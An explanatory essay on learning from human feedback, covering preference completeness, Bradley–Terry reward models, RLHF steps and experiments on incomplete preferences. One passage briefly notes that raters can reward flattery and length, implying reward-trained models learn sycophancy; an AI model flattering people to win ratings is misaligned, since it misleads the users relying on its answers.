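# Complete preferences and the limits of human raters in learning from feedback

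## What it means to learn a ranking from human ratings

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people judge what a system produces and the system changes in response. Developers use these methods when they cannot write down what they want as a rule. Nobody has a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the techniques behind ChatGPT. Smaller systems learn from a single person's answers, for example to gradually tune the settings of an exoskeleton or the colours of a photograph.

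A rater is a person who judges outputs so that a system can learn from the judgements. These may be ratings (a score for one output), comparisons (which of two is better) or rankings (an order over three or more). Developers mostly want to turn any of these into a single number for every possible output, higher for outputs people like more. Such numbers can represent a rater's preferences only if those preferences meet certain conditions.

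### Preferences that fit on one scale

Suppose someone with a worrying blood-pressure reading asks a chatbot how to eat less salt. Answer A gives four curt lines of advice that are almost entirely accurate. Answer B is warm and reassuring but less accurate. Answer A+ is the same as A, except that it corrects a small error about the amount of salt in a slice of bread.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which is distinct from the click a rater makes on a screen. The basic relation is "at least as good as". A rater prefers A to B if they find A at least as good as B but not B at least as good as A. If they find each at least as good as the other, they are indifferent, and a small improvement to either one would make them prefer it.

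This relation is assumed to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the rater prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that a rater who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states the theorem that, for a finite set of options, numbers can represent the rater's order if and only if it is complete and transitive. We can build these numbers by giving each option a point for every option, itself included, that it is at least as good as. If the rater finds A at least as good as B, transitivity means that A gets every point B gets, so A cannot score lower. If the rater strictly prefers A, then A scores higher, because A gets a point for being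 at least as good as A and B does not. Completeness guarantees that the rater's order relates every pair of options, as the scores do. If a rater likes A+ best, then A, then B, the scores are 3, 2 and 1.

The construction requires both assumptions. If preferences form a cycle, A's number would have to exceed B's, B's exceed C's, and C's exceed A's, which is impossible. Without completeness, two options may be incomparable, meaning that the rater neither prefers one nor finds them equal. No pair of numbers can represent this, since one number is always higher than, lower than or equal to another.

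Incomparability and indifference look the same to an observer, but comparing A+ with B can distinguish them. A rater who finds A and B exactly equal, and A+ better than A, should prefer A+ to B. If correcting the slip about bread leaves the rater just as torn between accuracy and warmth, A and B were not equal. Philosophers call this the small improvement argument, a name that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* credits to Ruth Chang. It is disputed whether people really lack a ranking in such cases or have one they fail to see.

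The scores built above give only the order of the options, but training a model involves averaging scores, and averages depend on the distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory gives an example. An even chance of scores 2 and 4 averages 3, so it beats an even chance of 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four scores in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5 and wins. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that preferences over gambles yield a scale with meaningful distances if they are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, continuity and independence. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert says the field relies on this result to justify a single reward number, and adds that in practice essentially none of its conditions hold.

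### From comparisons to a reward

People do not hand over scores on a meaningful scale. They say "this one", and not always consistently. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns such answers into scores by treating each choice as partly random. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB))).

When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives about 88%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of the mathematics, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that the formula assumes choices depend only on the difference in reward and are transitive, at least with high probability. They note that both assumptions fail in practice.

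A reward model is a learned function that gives each output one number meant to reflect human preference. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and attach a small extra layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single score. Each training example holds a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater rejected. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry chance of the rater's actual choice:

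loss = −log P(chosen over rejected).

When a rater has chosen B over A, the loss is about 0.31 if the model scores B one point above A, and about 1.31 if it scores B one point below. In the second case, the update to the two scores is nearly three times as strong. Over many thousands of updates, the model learns which features of a text go with being chosen, and can then score answers that no rater has seen. Most teams make only one pass through the data, because further passes tend to make the model fit the quirks of its examples.

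Training the reward model is the second of three steps. In the first, instruction tuning, developers train a language model further on questions paired with good answers, because a freshly trained model only continues whatever text it receives. The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. Direct preference optimization, a well-known shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, but it uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

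The reward is only a stand-in for what people want, so developers subtract a penalty, weighted by a setting β, for drifting away from the starting model. According to Raheja and Pochhi, the ideal solution to this trade-off makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). A one-point lead in reward for answer B over answer A therefore multiplies the odds of B against A by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Real training only approximates this solution, but it can still turn a modest preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model.

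### What human ratings still do in 2026

When developers first trained language models this way, human ratings were the only usable source of feedback. Developers now also use two cheaper sources. When a program can check the result, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, they reward correct answers directly. When it cannot, they often have a second AI model pick the better of two answers or mark one against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent.

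Human ratings are still used despite that price difference, but more for some purposes than others. In the September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert reports that AI-written examples have largely replaced human ones in instruction tuning. For preference data, academic studies find that AI judgements do about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still regard their human data as a competitive advantage. Some methods combine the two by sending difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge. In evaluation, AI judges do much of the scoring, but people still create the tests and reference answers.

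Only the companies that make the newest models know how much human and AI labeling goes into them, so this account relies on an informed insider's judgment rather than on figures. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. The claim that human labels have low bias deserves some caution, since the same textbook warns of raters who reward flattery and length.

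People also rank finished models. On Arena, a public site, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one or declare a tie. Lambert notes that the company behind Arena reached about $100 million in annualised revenue in 2026, within about eight months of starting to sell such comparisons to businesses.

### Loops with one person in them

In human-in-the-loop optimisation, a procedure repeatedly shows a person options, records the answer and uses it to choose the next options. Each answer takes someone's time, so the procedure has to learn from few of them, which Bayesian optimisation does well. It keeps a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that estimates how good each possible setting is and how uncertain that estimate is. A formula then picks the next setting to try, balancing settings that look good against those the person has hardly explored. *Efficient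 Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025) lists exoskeletons, haptic displays and design tools among the uses. In some versions the person rates each setting, and in others they only say which of two they prefer. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for common versions of the statistical model, the number of questions needed grows at essentially the same rate with comparisons alone as with numerical scores. The proof assumes that the person chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

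### Where completeness enters

All these formulas assume an idealised rater. Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 for a more modest account of choice, one that fits what he called the "computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". A boundedly rational rater has limited time, attention, memory and information, and so often relies on shortcuts. Such a rater may overlook a real difference between two answers or never form a preference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* calls the decisiveness that completeness requires more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality.

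Developers rarely state the assumption that preferences are complete, because their way of collecting data gives them an answer to every comparison. Many rating tasks are forced choices, which accept only a strict preference as an answer. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint. The grades were then reduced to a binary signal before training, a step Lambert describes as common. A rater who cannot weigh B's warmth against A's accuracy must still choose, and the data then records one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, just as it would after a confident judgement. If a preference is simply what a person chooses, then preferences are complete whenever the person must choose, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its entry on decision theory. On the more usual view, a preference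 is a judgement that explains the choice, so a forced choice does not by itself show that the rater had a preference.

A tie button helps raters express indifference, but answering "equal" still ranks the two options. To express incomparability, raters would need a "cannot say" answer, and even that may reflect missing information or low effort. The learning method would also need to be able to use that answer. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), written in 2022 but not posted until 2026, compared nine Bayesian optimisation methods. One of them modelled indifference, and none modelled incomplete preferences.

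The salt answers show what the omission can do. Suppose that raters choose A+ over A 73% of the time but are stuck between A and B, and between A+ and B, and their forced clicks split evenly on both pairs. No set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces all three results, because the even splits require A, B and A+ to have the same score, while the 73% requires a gap of 1 between A+ and A. With equally many clicks on each pair, the best-fitting scores put A+ about 0.3 points above B and A about 0.3 points below it. The fitted model then predicts that B beats A, and A+ beats B, 58% of the time. It places B halfway between two versions of the same curt answer, although no rater reported that order.

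## Deciding whether people have a complete ranking to report

If raters split evenly between the curt answer A and the warm answer B, they may have found the two equally good, had no ranking of them, or each made one up as they clicked. A single score per answer suits the first case but can mislead in the other two, so anyone who collects ratings needs some idea of which case is usual. Economists and survey researchers have argued about this for decades, and a few have run experiments in which people could decline to choose.

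### Completeness as a workable idealisation

The usual defence of completeness is that people have to act. Someone who cannot rank two insurance policies still buys one or goes without, and a developer whose raters cannot rank two answers still releases a model that gives one of them more often than the other.

Raters can also hesitate and still have complete preferences, because random error can explain the hesitation. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives a model in which each option has a fixed value, a random disturbance shifts that value at every comparison, and the person picks the option with the higher total. This model predicts nearly the same choices as the Bradley–Terry model. In it, a rater who hesitates between A and B just values them almost equally.

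Rationality may also give people a reason to have a complete ranking. Suppose someone prefers A+ to A but has no preference between either of them and B. They might trade A+ for B, then B for A, and end up with a worse version of what they started with. A complete and transitive ranking rules this out. The standard reply is that a person can remember having held A+ and refuse the second trade. This seems right, though it requires more memory of past choices than a rating interface usually provides.

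Some evidence supports the idealisation that people have a complete ranking. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them pick as many items from each menu as they liked. He then counted how many of each person's choices had to be deleted for the rest to fit a complete ranking with ties. The average was just under 11 of the 50. For 100 of the 138 people it was 15 or fewer, while simulated people choosing at random never got below 25. A complete ranking therefore described those 100 people fairly well, but most of them had at least one tie, so a method that accepts only strict preferences would have misdescribed them. Any incomparability would show up in this test as error, so it could account for some of the choices that didn't fit.

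### Several utilities instead of one

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theorem underlies the single reward number, had doubts about completeness. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) open *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* with a passage in which the two concede that it may be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two options they prefer nor call them equally desirable. Robert Aumann went further in 1962. He found completeness, like other axioms, inaccurate as a description, but he also found it hard to accept as an ideal, and asked, "Is it rational to force decisions in such cases?" Later authors sometimes report this question as a claim. For example, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, say Aumann argued that forcing a decision violates the person's rationality.

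Aumann showed that one utility function can still respect every preference such a person has. But the function will also rank pairs the person does not rank, and it is impossible to tell from its values alone which rankings are real. For example, a reward model fitted to the salt answers correctly scores A+ above A, but its placing of B between them is an artefact.

Efe Ok (2002), and then Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok (2004) for gambles, replaced the one utility with a set of them, U, and counted a preference only where the whole set agrees:

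A is at least as good as B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B) for every u in U.

If some utility functions in U rank A above B and others rank B above A, then A and B are incomparable. If U contains only one function, the rule reduces to ordinary utility.

Suppose a rater gives A a score of 8 for accuracy and 3 for warmth, and gives B a 4 and a 7. The rater considers any weight on accuracy between 40% and 60% reasonable, with the rest on warmth. At 40%, A totals 5.0 and B totals 5.8. At 60%, A totals 6.0 and B totals 5.2. Because the order depends on the weight, the rater has no preference between A and B. Correcting A's slip about bread raises its accuracy score to 8.2. The corrected answer, A+, beats A at every weight in the range, but it still loses to B at 40% and beats B at 60%. A would need an accuracy score above 10 to beat B across the whole range.

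A person can also be unsure about facts. Truman Bewley's version of the theory keeps one utility but allows a set of probabilities, and again counts a preference only when one option is better under all of them. Nielsen and Rigotti give the example of someone who cannot choose between insurance policies, either because they don't know how likely they are to fall ill or because they don't know how much risk they can stand. More information helps with the first problem but not the second. For the salt answers, the rater might not know whether B's errors could hurt anyone, or might know that and still not know how much to value a reassuring tone.

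### The small-improvement test

If the rater above had one fixed weight of 50%, A and B would tie at 5.5 each, and any correction to A, however slight, would make the rater prefer A. The small-improvement test works because a slight correction is not enough to settle the choice when the rater has a range of weights.

The same rater has to compare B with A, B with A+, and A+ with A. The last comparison shows whether they noticed the improvement and care about it. The improvement also has to be small. If the rater's weights ran only from 49% to 51%, the correction to 8.2 would be enough to make them prefer A+ to B, and they would be wrongly classified as indifferent between A and B.

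The test can also wrongly indicate that a person's ranking is incomplete. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2022) describes R. Duncan Luce's 1956 idea of a person who has one scale of value but notices only differences above a certain size. If A is at 0, B at 0.75 and A+ at 1.5, and the smallest noticeable difference is 1, the person prefers A+ to A but cannot tell B from either. Incomparability would produce the same pattern, but here the person's underlying scale is complete.

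A second improvement of the same size takes the curt answer to 3, and no answer can be within 1 of both 0 and 3. So if the rater has a single scale with a fixed threshold, two noticeable improvements in a row must always produce a preference. If they don't, the rater either has no single scale or finds unlike answers much harder to compare than two versions of the same one. The second possibility is quite plausible, and this test cannot exclude it.

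Pooling answers from many raters causes a worse false positive. Suppose half the raters firmly prefer accuracy and the other half warmth. The group splits evenly on A against B and on A+ against B, and almost everyone prefers A+ to A. This is the small-improvement pattern, even though no rater is undecided. The test is informative only when applied to one rater at a time, and with forced choices that rater has to answer each comparison several times.

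Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, distinguish indifference from indecisiveness by looking at choices from larger menus, where a person may find several options acceptable. Under a consistency rule that economists usually impose, someone who has accepted A when B was available must also accept A whenever they accept B and A is available. A rater torn between accuracy and warmth can break this rule. They would accept either A or B when offered just those two, but if A+, an improved version of A, were added, they would accept A+ or B and reject A. An indifferent rater would accept only A+, since they consider it better than both A and B, and so would not break the rule.

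Eliaz and Ok therefore weaken the rule. The person may reject A unless, for every option they now accept, they have at some point accepted A with that option on offer. The torn rater has never accepted A with A+ on offer, so rejecting A is consistent. A person is then indifferent between two options if swapping one for the other never changes how they treat any third option.

Ok and Tserenjigmid extend this to repeated single choices. In one of their examples, a person picks x half the time against y and half the time against z, but always picks y over z. Indecision can produce this pattern, but a complete ranking with random tie-breaking cannot. Their definitions count a preference as strict only if the person never picks the other option, though they admit that a 99% to 1% split looks more like a preference with an occasional mistake. Human raters rarely make the same choice every time,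 so anyone who applies the method to ratings has to decide how consistent the choices must be to count as a strict preference.

### Preferences made when someone asks

Both accounts so far assume that the rater has preferences, complete or partial, before being asked. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. His best-known evidence involves pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people choose the first bet and then name a higher price for the second. A complete and fixed ranking of the bets cannot explain both answers, but an incomplete one might, if people cannot compare the two bets. Nielsen and Rigotti note that some economists read such reversals this way, so the bets alone do not establish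 Slovic's view.

Philip Converse, a political scientist, had found something similar in opinion surveys. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, people's answers matched about as well after four years as after two. If opinions had drifted gradually, the answers would have matched less well after four years. Converse concluded that a minority held a firm view and the others answered more or less at random because they had to tell the interviewer something.

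Raters may answer out of the same politeness. A rater who has never considered how much warmth matters in dietary advice will still choose a response, and that choice looks like any other in the data. A constructed preference can still be useful, since a rater who thinks the matter through may keep to the result. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues report some evidence of this kind of learning. When they required people to choose among consumer goods, the choices grew more consistent during the experiment, even without new information. If raters learn in this way, a model that gives their early and late answers equal weight ignores the change.

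### What a forced answer does to a rational rater

Benavoli and colleagues argue that forcing an answer can make a rational person look irrational. They describe a person with two utilities, such as accuracy and warmth, who chooses consistently when the two agree. When they conflict and the interface requires an answer, the person combines them using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next, and so might pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday. A system that assumes a single utility will model that change as a mistake.

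Write d1 for A's lead over B on the first utility and d2 for its lead on the second, with a minus sign where A is behind. If the weight on the first utility averages t and has a standard deviation of τ, the paper's result is

P(A over B) ≈ Φ( (t·d1 + (1 − t)·d2) / (τ·|d1 − d2|) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. The upper part is A's lead at the average weight. The lower part is the apparent noise, which grows as the two criteria pull apart.

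With the earlier scores, an average weight of one half and a τ of 0.1, A and B split evenly. A+ leads B by 0.1 on average, but the noise is 0.82, so A+ wins only 55% of the time. A+ also leads A by 0.1, but with noise of only 0.02, so it wins practically always. The Bradley–Terry model has to give A+ the same probability of winning in both pairs because the gap in average score is the same.

The derivation holds if the person's answers wobble, but it depends entirely on that assumption. (The paper's printed condition for incomparability has a sign reversed, which does not affect the result.) A person who settles every such conflict in favour of accuracy will give steady answers that look like a complete ranking. Forcing a choice then hides the incomparability instead of making the person look irrational. For someone auditing the data, this may be worse, since no consistency check would detect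 the incomparability.

A defender of completeness could also point out that the formula contains a single utility, the mixture at the average weight. A learner who let the noise differ from pair to pair could in principle recover it, and might say that an average trade-off was all anyone wanted. The result therefore shows that constant noise is the wrong assumption for such a person and that an even split may hide a conflict, but it does not show that one number is useless. Benavoli and colleagues also call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start". To support that claim, they need a case where the difference between a tie and a conflict has consequences. They offer a game in which an AI system can act, do nothing or ask the human. A system that is certain of the human's utility and regards the human as error-prone never asks. This argument is stronger against systems that have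 no uncertainty about what people want than against systems that have some.

### Experiments in which people could decline to choose

A forced choice doesn't directly reveal indecision, so experimenters have to give people another option. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) had participants sign up for two sessions and choose between a sure sum and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. Participants could commit at once and earn a small bonus, or postpone the choice to the second session. Someone who is merely indifferent should take the bonus. Participants turned it down often enough for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to call preferences "significantly incomplete". Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, adds that the degree of incompleteness hardly changed with the riskiness of the lottery.

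In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) let people leave a choice to chance. Their 55 participants made a list of 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 by drawing their own colour. The first urn's mix was known and went from all red to all black in steps of five balls, while the second urn's mix was unknown and never changed. A third option, "I am indifferent between the two urns", left the decision to a fair random device. If a person gives the unknown urn a single value, the known urn can match that value at only one point on the list, so that person should take the third option at most once.

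Cettolin and Riedl excluded people who made plainly bad choices at the ends of the list, leaving 35. Of these, 48% took the coin flip more than once, mostly in neighbouring rows. In a second group, which was offered a sure €7.50 instead of the unknown urn, only 10% took the coin flip more than once. Carelessness or a failure to notice small differences should have affected both groups. In a third group, the prize for the unknown urn rose to €20, and the coin flips moved to rows where the known urn had better odds. This shift would be expected if people were weighing a range of beliefs about the unknown urn.

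Nielsen and Rigotti asked more directly. Their 639 participants compared gambles that paid according to whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Each participant made 50 comparisons with four possible answers (the first is better, the second is better, exactly the same, don't know) and the same 50 with only the first two. To give people a reason to be honest, the researchers used the four-way answers to estimate each person's tastes, then used the estimate to choose for that person in a new question and paid them according to the choice. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate.

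Of these participants, 39% said "don't know" at least once, but participants overall gave that answer in only about 3% of comparisons. Those who ever gave it did so about 7% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choice probably captures people's tastes fairly well in tasks this simple, which supports the practical defence of completeness.

The pattern of people's hesitation fits the idea of several utilities better than a single one. People said "exactly the same" about gambles with similar payoffs and "don't know" about gambles that were further apart, at an average distance of 9.2 against 6.0 in one set of comparisons and 6.3 against 4.7 in the other. If both answers were only signs of a near-tie on one scale, there would be no obvious reason for this difference. People also seemed to distinguish between the two answers. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% called the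 two the same and under 1% said "don't know".

Forcing people to choose made their answers less coherent. Cycles appeared in 4.0% of forced choices and in 1.7% of the strict preferences people gave freely. The 1.7% rises to 3.3% if contradictions involving an "exactly the same" answer also count, which means much of the difference depends on how one treats ties.

Even when people had freely stated a strict preference between two gambles, they also chose the other one in 14% of cases when forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest interpreting these reversals as incompleteness that people are unaware of, which would mean that 98% of participants have incomplete preferences. But random mistakes could also produce a figure that high. If every participant slipped at random in 14% of about 45 comparisons, only about one in a thousand would have no reversals. It is more informative that the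 questions on which some people said "don't know" were largely the ones on which others reversed themselves, with correlations of 0.80 and 0.83. Some comparisons are hard, and people answer them inconsistently when forced to choose.

Missing information was not the main reason people said "don't know". Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% said it at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When the researchers stated the odds, the share was almost unchanged at 37%. This seems to conflict with Cettolin and Riedl's finding that participants largely stopped flipping coins once the unknown urn was gone. The results probably differ because only one number changed from row to row in Cettolin and Riedl's simpler list, while Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles required people to trade one prize against another.

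### What else these measures may pick up

People who have a complete ranking may also want to avoid choosing in any of these ways. Someone may postpone because they expect to learn something or like to keep their options open. Cettolin and Riedl make this objection to Danan and Ziegelmeyer, whose conclusion depends on the assumption that only indecisive people will pay to wait.

People with complete preferences may also choose the coin flip. Someone who worries that the unknown urn holds few balls of their colour can reduce that risk by letting the coin choose the urn, and may prefer this to picking either urn themselves. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, list three reasons people deliberately randomise: indifference, this kind of hedging, and incomplete preferences. They still find choices that flexible models of complete preferences often cannot explain.

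*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), the published version of the study, added a task to distinguish incomplete preferences from a liking for randomising. Among the participants whose choices had clashed with complete preferences, about half behaved as incompleteness implies, about a third behaved as if they liked randomising, and the rest fitted both explanations. These participants were about half of the total, so the share who clearly show incompleteness is nearer a quarter than the half that the working paper had suggested.

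A free "don't know" option avoids the appeal of waiting or of chance, but it works only if people recognize when they don't know. It may also attract people who want to avoid effort. In Nielsen and Rigotti's data, "don't know" was the slowest answer, averaging 10.5 seconds compared with 8.8 for a strict preference. This suggests that people weren't choosing it out of laziness, but the difference was not statistically significant.

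Whether people admit indecision also seems to depend on what they give up by doing so. In Nielsen and Rigotti's review of earlier experiments, about 10% of people admitted indecision when the experimenter would then choose for them, 35% when deferring had a small cost, and 87% when they could say they were unsure at no cost. The tasks differed too much for a strict comparison, but the results vary so widely that any single figure for how many people have incomplete preferences would be misleading.

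### Signs to look for in a rating task

All of these experiments concern money or goods for the participant's own use. Raters of language models judge texts, usually for other people's benefit and under written guidelines. Incomparability is probably more common among texts than among two-outcome gambles because texts differ in more ways. Nielsen and Rigotti also expect it to be more common in complex choices generally. But a guideline such as "accuracy first, then tone" can supply a ranking that the rater lacks. The ratings then show how well raters applied the guideline writer's ranking.

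A judgement is likely to be complete when one criterion decides it and the difference is easy to see. Examples are comparing A+ with A and judging which of two summaries contains fewer factual errors. In a further experiment by Nielsen and Rigotti, two gambles had the same hidden prize in one outcome, but in the other outcome one paid $14 and the other paid $8, and 94% of people had a strict preference between them. Some noise remains even in easy comparisons. When one gamble paid more in both outcomes, people picked it 89% of the time.

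Completeness is doubtful when each option is better on a different criterion, when the options are very different, or when the rater has never had to weigh the values involved. The question of whether a chatbot should comfort or correct a grieving user may meet all three conditions.

A rater who lacks information can look the same as one whose preferences are incomplete. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid prizes so that two gambles could differ by an unknown amount, or made people do arithmetic to work out the amounts, between 36% and 51% of people answered "don't know" to each comparison. Drago and colleagues also distinguish ambiguous or incomplete requests from real conflicts between objectives, and they note that common practice discards the answers that result from either. The two problems need different remedies. A developer can supply missing facts and ask again, but a rater who still can't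 choose probably faces a conflict of values.

A small pilot can check whether raters have a complete ranking before the main collection starts. It needs some pairs of answers that raters find hard to compare, a version of one answer in each pair with a single visible correction, and another version with two. The same raters should see every combination more than once, spaced out so that they do not repeat a remembered choice. If the first correction settles the choice, the original pair was close to a tie and a single score is enough. If a rater still cannot choose after two corrections, the developer can ask a separate question for each criterion or write down how to weigh the criteria.

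## What rating, comparing and ranking each assume about the rater

Even a rater with a complete ranking has to report it by answering some kind of question, and each kind adds its own assumptions. Ou and colleagues classify the questions by how many options the rater sees at once and by whether the rater gives each option a value or puts the options in order. The kind of question also determines whether the data can show a gap or a cycle in the rater's preferences.

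### Separate ratings

A rater who scores answers one at a time never compares two of them, yet the scores rank every pair. If the curt answer A gets 5 out of 7 and the warm answer B gets 6, the data ranks B above A, even if the rater could not have chosen between them. Because numbers are always ordered, a single round of ratings is complete and free of cycles even when the rater's preferences are neither. The scores don't show whether the rater found two answers incomparable, except perhaps when the rater sees the same answer again and scores it differently.

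Rating assumes that the scale stays fixed. A 5 must mean the same for dietary advice as for a poem, and the same at the end of a session as at the start. If developers pool ratings from several people, it must also mean the same to each of them. Ou and colleagues doubt that it does, because people are poor at absolute judgements, read the labels differently and anchor on what they have just seen. A scale can also be too coarse. A rater might give responses A and A+ both a 5, but see at once that A+ is better when comparing them side by side.

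Averaging ratings also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. Some methods avoid this assumption by treating ratings only as ordered classes. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, train simulated robots on clips that people have labelled, for example, "bad", "neutral" or "good". At each step the method draws one clip from each class, ranks the clips by predicted reward and adjusts the reward model where its ranking differs from the order of the labels. It ignores the distance between classes and leaves clips within a class unordered.

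Kharyal and colleagues prove that this method finds exactly the reward functions that are consistent with the labels. The proof assumes that the rater has one fixed reward function and sorts clips into classes without error. In practice, they let classes merge and new ones appear during training, partly because people's standards shift. This helps when raters want finer or coarser distinctions, but not much when a rater starts to call "good" what they used to call "neutral", because the old and new labels then contradict each other.

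One clear advantage of ratings is that a rater can mark two clips as both bad, whereas a comparison can show at most that they are equally good.

### Forced comparisons

A forced comparison needs no scale. It imposes completeness by making the rater pick one answer from each pair, but it does not impose transitivity, so the rater's choices can form a cycle. Three answers make three pairs, which gives eight possible sets of choices. Six of these put the answers in order and two are cycles, so a rater clicking at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

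The cycle appears only if someone asks about all three pairs, which often doesn't happen. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that when a language model writes two new answers for every question, each answer appears in only one comparison. Such a dataset cannot contain a cycle among its answers, so finding none is no evidence that raters' preferences are transitive.

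A single comparison also leaves out how much better the preferred answer is. The Bradley–Terry model estimates this from how often people disagree with each other or with themselves. But a rater who always picks the better answer gives the same replies whether the difference is trivial or huge.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show what this can cost. In a version of their example with numbers filled in, a model has to use one style for three prompts:

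| Style | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Playful | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The thorough style is worth most overall. But if each style gets a point for every rival it beats on each prompt, terse gets 4, thorough 3 and playful 2. This is the Borda count, a voting rule, and standard reward learning from pairs orders options the same way. Terse beats thorough only narrowly on two prompts and loses badly on the third, but it still wins because the comparisons don't record the size of each win.

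Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any learning algorithm, some set of values makes the loss severe, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model can choose between. Because this is a worst-case result, it does not show that comparisons usually do badly.

Separate ratings could distinguish 0.9 from 0.5, but only if a score kept the same meaning from one rating to the next. Choosing between ratings and plain comparisons is therefore partly a choice between trusting raters to report the strength of a preference and losing that information. Some questions ask both which option is better and by how much, such as the eight-point comparison scale that Anthropic used. Plain comparisons remain common because they are simple and fit naturally into models of choice, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement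 Learning* (2026).

### Rankings and best-of-several choices

In a forced ranking, the rater puts several answers in order without ties. This imposes both completeness and transitivity within the set. Someone whose preferences form a cycle cannot report it, because any order they give will contradict at least one of those preferences.

Ranking does not require a rater to be consistent across sets, so the same rater can put A above C in one set and C above A in another. If two sets have no answer in common, their rankings don't show how the sets compare, so the worst answer in one may be better than the best in the other. A reward model still scores all the answers on one scale by relying on features that the texts share. The data doesn't show how answers to different prompts compare, because the loss only compares answers to the same prompt.

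Picking the best of several answers demands less of the rater, who must find one answer best but need not order the rest. Someone who cannot compare A with B could still pick a third answer that was both more accurate and warmer than either. Ou and colleagues note that such a choice leaves the order of the losing options unspecified, so the relation among those options may count as incomplete. With four answers, the choice settles only the three of the six pairs that include the winner.

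Developers can also discard ranking information they already have. Tang and Feng (2025) observe in *Beyond Pairwise* that many academic studies score several answers with a reward model and then train on only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones.

### How much one reply can carry

Information theory gives an upper limit on what a reply can tell the person who collects it. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely, and a question with n possible replies can carry at most log₂ n bits. For four answers to the same prompt, the limits are:

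| Question | Possible replies | Most information | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these two is better? | 2 | 1 bit | 1 of 6 |
| Which of the four is best? | 4 | 2 bits | 3 of 6 |
| Which is best, and which is second? | 12 | 3.6 bits | 5 of 6 |
| Rank all four | 24 | 4.6 bits | 6 of 6 |
| Rate each from 1 to 7 | 2,401 | 11.2 bits | 6 of 6, some as ties |

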